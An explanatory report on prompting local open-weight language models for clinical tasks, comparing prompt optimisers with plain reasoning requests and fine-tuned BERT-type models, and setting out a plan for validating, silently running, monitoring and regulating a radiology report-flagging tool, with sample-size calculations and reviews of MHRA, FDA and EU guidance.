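Elaborate prompt optimisation may add little to a plain request for reasoning. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) connected DSPy to HELM, a standard testing framework with a medical branch, MedHELM. They compared a baseline prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and two optimisers, BFRS and MIPROv2. BFRS searches for good solved examples, while MIPROv2 searches for examples and instructions together. The table averages their results for the two open-weight models across four medical tests: MEDEC, medical calculations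 and two sets of exam questions.

| Model | Baseline | Step-by-step reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% |

Asking for reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement. It added 164 tokens to each prompt, while the optimisers added more than 1,700, mostly in the form of solved examples. The largest gains were in medical calculation, where Qwen3 4B's score rose from 4.7% to 20.8% with reasoning alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan, by contrast, reported that MedGemma's performance dropped when they asked it to reason, although their scoring probably explains much of that drop.

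The optimisers may have done so little because they had few cases for choosing between prompts. Aali and colleagues used at most 100 selection cases per test, too few to distinguish prompts that differ by 2 or 3 points. On MMLU-Pro, a general test with only 35 selection cases, the prompt MIPROv2 chose for Llama scored 56.5%, against 64.7% for the baseline and 68.5% for plain reasoning. Myles and colleagues had 574 selection cases and 2,189 for feedback.

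Optimisation can also conflict with the reason for running a model locally, which is to keep records confidential. The reflector has to read the cases the model got wrong. Myles and Conway both used a commercial GPT model as the reflector, which was possible because their development texts contained no confidential records. A hospital working with real notes would need a local reflector. Myles and colleagues also had Qwen3 models revise their own prompts, which usually helped.

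### Moving a prompt to another model

A hospital that replaces its model will want to keep a prompt that took months to develop. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a prompt developed on Llama 3.3 70B worked better on a second model. The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt, using 93 notes. The first only stated the task. The second added the definitions of the diagnostic codes and told the model to ignore symptoms the patient denied. The third told it not to make assumptions. The fourth had the model extract symptoms in one step and assign codes in another, and a program then deleted any answer containing a warning word such as "possible" or "implied".

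On 500 new notes, Llama had an F1 of 0.73 and gpt-oss 120B had 0.88. Both found about the same share of the symptoms (86% and 87%), but only 63% of the symptoms Llama reported were correct, compared with 89% for gpt-oss. The development notes may have contributed to Llama's false alarms. All 93 described heart or breathing symptoms, while many of the 500 new notes had none, so the researchers could not see during development how Llama handled notes without these symptoms.

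The London results are less encouraging. Mistral 7B, on which Agarwal and colleagues developed their prompt, beat the larger Mixtral 8×7B by 2.0 points at King's and 3.5 at the other trust. The prompt may have suited Mistral 7B in particular, though Llama 3 70B scored higher than both. A hospital that has kept its labelled cases can get round this problem by running the automatic optimisation program again for the new model, but it would still have to test the result as a new prompt.

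### Training a smaller model instead

Agarwal and colleagues also tried an approach without prompts. They used eight published BERT-type models, which are much smaller than Llama and classify text instead of writing it. They first hid 25% to 35% of the words in the hospitals' unlabelled reports and trained each model to guess them. They then trained each model on 1,743 labelled King's reports to separate normal from abnormal. The table compares the balanced accuracy of these models with that of the prompted ones.

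| Method | King's | Guy's and St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models, second stage only (average) | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| BERT-type models, first stage on King's reports (average) | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| BERT-type models, first stage on both trusts' reports (average) | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Word counts with a simple statistical classifier | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 97.1% | 94.0% |

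The adapted models matched Llama at King's and were slightly ahead at the other trust, where their 1.5-point lead amounts to four or five of the 283 reports. The prompted Mistral did worse there than a method that only counts words. A hospital that can't run a 70-billion-parameter model should therefore try the simple methods before spending weeks on a prompt.

The models differed much more in the hardware they needed than in accuracy. Llama 3 70B needed eight A100 graphics cards, each with 40 gigabytes of memory. The first training stage took a median of 33 hours on one card with less than 16 gigabytes, and even 1,000 unlabelled reports seemed to help. The second stage took about ten minutes, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,400 labelled reports.

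In Lausanne, the advantage of training looked even greater, but the prompted models' scores are suspicious. A BERT-type model trained on 3,010 of the hospital's documents had an F1 of 0.94 at finding names, dates and other personal details, while the best of the six prompted models had 0.34. Five of the six scored zero on names, the sixth scored 0.84, and none scored above 0.06 on telephone numbers, which should be among the easiest details to recognise. A mismatch between the replies and the scoring program seems more likely than an inability to recognise names. The prompts included no examples, and revising them on a few dozen letters might have exposed the problem.

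Agarwal and colleagues recommend training a small model where a hospital has enough labelled reports, and prompting a model such as Llama 3 70B where labels are scarce. A trained model doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, but it needs new labelled cases for each new question. With a prompted model, a hospital can change the question by editing a sentence, but it then has to check the new prompt against labelled reports.

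## Testing prompts before clinical use

Suppose a hospital wants a local open-weight model to read each finished radiology report and flag the ones a doctor must act on that day, such as a report of a new blood clot in the lungs. The most dangerous error is failing to flag an urgent report, which may then wait in a queue with the routine ones.

Nobody appears to have tested a complete plan for approving a prompt for clinical use. Experiments support some steps in the plan below, and the rest are only inferences from those experiments.

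| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model file, template, system instruction, quantization and software | Experiments in which each of these changed a model's answers or accuracy |
| 2. Collect realistic wordings from staff | Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' experiment with twelve clinicians |
| 3. Have clinicians confirm that the wordings mean the same | Two 2026 studies of reworded cases; the method below is an inference |
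| 4. Set limits for average, worst-case and group results | Inference |
| 5. Test on unseen local reports | Agarwal and colleagues' models, which lost 3 to 6 points at a second hospital trust |
| 6. Run silently beside normal care | One company's comparison of simulated and real use |
| 7. Monitor | Weak evidence from a simulation; mostly inference |
| 8. Retest after any change | Experiments on prompts, models and software; how much to retest is an inference |

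### Preparing the test

The hospital first saves the whole set-up as one numbered version, including the temperature, the reply limit and the program that reads the answer. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can later confirm that nobody has replaced the model file. Liu and colleagues advise clinicians to record each important revision of a prompt and the output it produced. The team then runs the same prompt twice on the same reports to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

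Next, about ten radiologists and ward doctors each write an instruction from the same definition of "urgent", without seeing the model's replies. The team also collects reports written in different styles, because the report is part of the prompt. One radiologist may put the conclusion first, while another may dictate a single paragraph full of abbreviations.

Two of these instructions may not mean the same thing. A report that a known lung clot has shrunk with treatment might be flagged under an instruction to look for "an urgent finding", but not under one to check whether a doctor needs to act today. To find such differences, two clinicians can apply each instruction to 20 borderline reports without seeing the model's answers. If they flag different reports under the two instructions, the hospital has to decide which meaning it wants before it tests the model.

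The team should set its limits before it sees any results. For example, it might require the chosen prompt to catch at least 95% of urgent reports, and every staff-written version to do no more than 3 points worse. It also needs limits on false alarms and on differences between patient groups, hospital sites and types of scan. Doctors have to choose the actual limits by considering what happens to a patient whose report gets no flag, and how many urgent reports the hospital already overlooks.

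Statistical significance alone doesn't show whether a change in accuracy matters clinically. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a programme in which the UK's medical device regulator examines its rules with the developers of real AI products. The report distinguishes statistically significant changes from clinically important ones. In a very large test, a harmless fall of 0.2 points can be statistically significant, while in a small test a serious fall of 5 points may not be. Experts in the programme also preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity instead of relying on a single accuracy figure.

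### How many reports the test needs

When Agarwal and colleagues made small changes to their prompt for brain scan reports, Llama 3 70B lost up to 2.3 points. A hospital that wants to detect a fall of that size in accuracy can run the old and new prompts on the same reports and estimate the number it needs with

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

d is the fall in accuracy to detect, and q is the share of reports that only one of the two prompts gets right. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With d = 0.023 and q = 0.05, n is about 730.

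| Share of reports with different results (q) | Reports needed to detect a 2.3-point fall | Reports needed to detect a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 730 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,470 | 310 |
| 20% | 2,960 | 620 |

A yes-or-no flag makes this comparison much less work, because two prompts that give a report the same flag are either both right or both wrong. Radiologists need to read only the reports on which the flags differ, about 37 of the 730, without knowing which prompt produced which flag. If the old prompt is right on 27 of them and the new one on 10, accuracy has fallen by 2.3 percentage points. The hospital can also estimate q before the test by running both prompts on a few hundred unlabelled reports and counting the flags that change.

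Two prompts may differ in accuracy even if a test finds no significant difference between them. If they flag 5% of 100 reports differently, and each is right on about half of those, the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 percentage points, so the new prompt could still be 4 points worse. With 730 reports, the margin is ±1.6 points, small enough to rule out a 2.3-point fall.

The comparison doesn't show how many urgent reports either prompt misses. For that, radiologists have to label a set of reports in full. Suppose the prompt misses none of 300 urgent reports. The highest miss rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

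(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 1%. In a hospital with 1,000 urgent reports a year, the tool could still miss about ten of them. Running five wordings on the same 300 reports doesn't turn them into 1,500 independent cases.

All 300 reports must be urgent. If only 5% of reports are urgent, 300 consecutive reports contain about 15, and a model that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate of 18%. The hospital would need about 6,000 consecutive reports to find 300 urgent ones. It could find them faster by searching its records of phone calls about urgent findings, but that would leave out urgent reports that nobody recognised at the time, which may also be the hardest for the model.

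A test set with extra urgent reports also makes the share of flags that are wrong look smaller than it will be in ordinary use. Suppose the tool catches 95% of urgent reports and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones. If half the test reports are urgent, 95% of its flags are correct. In ordinary use, 2,000 reports might include 100 urgent ones. The tool would flag 95 of those and 95 routine reports, so half its flags would be wrong.

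Comparing patient groups also requires many urgent reports. With 100 urgent reports from men and 100 from women, and a true detection rate of 90% for both, the margin of error for the difference in detection rates is about ±8 percentage points. A small hospital may have to combine its results with those of other hospitals that run exactly the same version.

### From silent running to later changes

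In a silent run, the model processes new reports as they arrive, but the treating doctors don't see its flags. The best reason for doing this comes from tests by Tortus AI, whose software writes notes from recorded consultations, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). A program that removes unsupported statements cut their share of the text from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated use, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. A second safeguard, against attempts to manipulate the model, worked in simulation but had little effect in practice because real users rarely made such attempts. Tortus tested its own product, but it had little reason to make the real-world results look worse than the simulated ones.

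Radiologists would have to check unflagged reports as well as flagged ones during the silent run. In the example of 2,000 reports, the tool leaves 1,810 unflagged, and five of these are urgent, so a radiologist would have to reread about 360 unflagged reports, on average, to find one miss. They could reread fewer by also running the tool with some of the staff's other wordings and checking the reports flagged only in those runs. This would not find urgent reports that went unflagged in every run, so the hospital would still need to check a random sample of unflagged reports. The radiologists must also be able to alert the treating doctor at once if they find an urgent report that normal care has overlooked.

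Once the tool is in use, the hospital can track the share of reports it flags, the share of its replies that are unreadable, and how often doctors reject a flag. None of these would reliably reveal missed reports, so the random checks have to continue.

A trial by NHS England, in the same MHRA publication, suggests that automatic monitoring can miss important changes. The trial used commercial Claude models to summarise artificial hospital notes. The team added an invented disease to the notes halfway through the monitoring period, but the quality scores didn't reveal the change. The surrounding text contained enough information for the model to write a normal-looking summary, and the grading model had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details from those patients' notes. NHS England concluded that monitoring the incoming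 notes and getting quick feedback from users would work better.

The trial's main purpose was to try out a predetermined change control plan, in which a developer lists the changes it expects to make and the test each must pass. NHS England's plan covered six kinds of prompt change, including new terminology and corrections after a supplier updates a component. As a test, the team added a role to the summarisation prompt. A "senior consultant physician" role made the summaries more complete, and an "administrative assistant" role made them more readable.

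But a language model gave these scores, and nobody had calibrated it against human judgment. When the team ran the same notes 500 times, the completeness score varied widely, and NHS England decided that the measure was probably inadequate. The evidence that the consultant role improved completeness is therefore weak. To replace the measure, clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers them once from the notes and once from the summary, and a program compares the two sets of answers.

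Whenever the team changes the saved version of the radiology tool, it should run a new comparison on reports that it didn't use to choose the change. It should compare each new version with both the latest version and the one it originally approved. If it compared only with the latest version and accepted a loss of 1 point each time, five updates could add up to a loss of 5 points. The team should also keep the previous version installed so that it can switch back within minutes.

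### How one company tested its prompts

Tortus had earlier published a detailed example of testing successive prompts, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). It reports 18 experiments on writing clinical notes from consultation transcripts, nearly all with the commercial model GPT-4. Each used 25 consultations, mostly from a public collection of mock primary care visits.

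Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for hallucinations, which are statements that the transcript doesn't support. They also checked every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Across all the experiments, 1.47% of note sentences contained a hallucination and the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often major (44% compared with 17%).

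| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules | Major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Model lists facts before writing the note | Major: 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Successive revisions of a prompt for JSON notes | All: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract the facts first, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, so they rejected the change. Extracting facts first sounds like a sensible precaution, and a team that relied on intuition or read only a few notes might have adopted it.

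The improvements are less certain. With the new template and style rules, major hallucinations fell from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly 38% of the time. The fall in major omissions is better evidence, although a single bad note can contain several omissions. The researchers aimed to change one thing at a time, but this revision reorganised the note, added rules for recording drugs and symptoms, and dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death", so nobody can tell which change helped.

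The third change eliminated major omissions, but it was tested on only 25 consultations. By the same calculation as for the radiology reports, up to 11% of similar consultations could still produce one. The researchers also used these results to revise the prompts, so the best prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations.

The abstract describes the major error rates as lower than those previously reported for human note-takers. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes for comparison, however, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more but omitted less. All the authors worked for Tortus, which sells software for this task, although the paper declares no competing interests. Checking every sentence and grading harm, as they did, are still good methods for a hospital to copy. The hospital would need more consultations, including some not used to revise the prompt,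 which it would keep for a final test.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

In the United States, much depends on whether the tool counts as a medical device. The FDA sets out its position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically made software for time-critical decisions a device, but kept it in at least one place. It is therefore unclear whether a tool that flags urgent reports is a device. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the January 6 version could allow wider use of language models in radiology.

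If the tool is a device, its developer can ask the FDA to approve a change control plan along with the product. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make the changes it lists without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's summary of this guidance doesn't mention prompts, but developers could presumably include prompt edits in the plan. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

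The FDA also published a broader draft in January 2025, which Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as covering the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices. The FDA later put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance. Both documents contain recommendations that are not legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Taylor Wessing notes that AI medical devices must meet these duties as well as the existing device rules, although some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to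 be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it doesn't mention prompts or specify how many wordings to test.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, discusses prompts more directly, listing prompt modifications among the updates that developers have to manage while keeping a device within its intended purpose. But NHS England found that existing guidance on change control plans was not specific enough about prompt edits, or about small changes that add up to a large one. UK law had no formal route for such plans during the trial. Hogan Lovells reports that draft regulations would create one for software.

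According to the MHRA's case study report, the new provisions would apply only to products overseen by an independent approved body, which excludes Class I, the lowest-risk category. NHS England intends to self-certify its summarisation tool as Class I, so this tool, which was used to test a change control plan, would fall outside the formal route. The rules may change again, because the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations in September and the government has not yet responded.

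Reporting standards are meant to make published studies easier to judge. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for medical studies of language models, researchers should describe how they designed and selected their prompts and what data they used to do so. A study can meet that requirement after testing only one wording. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested the model on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients.

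### Are a fixed prompt and human review enough?

A hospital could object that much of this testing is unnecessary because its software sends the same instruction with every radiology report, and doctors can't reword it. It could also argue that a radiologist has already read the scan and another doctor will eventually read the report, whether or not the software flags it.

The first part of this objection is partly right, because a hospital with a fixed instruction mainly needs the score for that instruction. Testing other wordings is still useful during development, since it can reveal a model that is unusually sensitive to wording. But radiologists write reports in different styles, and Hager and colleagues found that reordering test results changed diagnoses under a fixed instruction. A hospital with a fixed prompt can therefore test fewer instructions, but not fewer kinds of report. The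 setup also stays fixed only until somebody edits the prompt or replaces the model.

Human review works better for some errors than for others. A doctor who opens a flagged report can quickly recognise a false alarm, but a report that the tool fails to flag stays in the routine queue, where a doctor may read it too late. The tool could even lengthen this delay if staff start to read unflagged reports later than they used to. In a summary, a doctor can notice a strange statement more easily than a missing one, unless they also read the original notes.

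Reviewers may also become less careful as they grow to trust a tool. In real use, about 99% of the content in Tortus's notes was supported by the consultation, so a doctor could read a lot of correct text before reaching an error. The MHRA concludes that developers shouldn't treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard. That conclusion is plausible, but it is based largely on discussions with experts rather than measurements of how doctors' attention changed. NHS England planned to test for over-reliance but ran out of time. A related project recorded how much users edited each summary before accepting it, but fewer edits could mean either that users had stopped checking or that the summaries had improved.

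A hospital could tell these explanations apart by having a second doctor carefully check a random sample of the summaries that users accepted. For the radiology tool, the regular rereading of unflagged reports would serve the same purpose. If a hospital counts human review as a safeguard, it should measure how many of the model's errors the reviewers catch.
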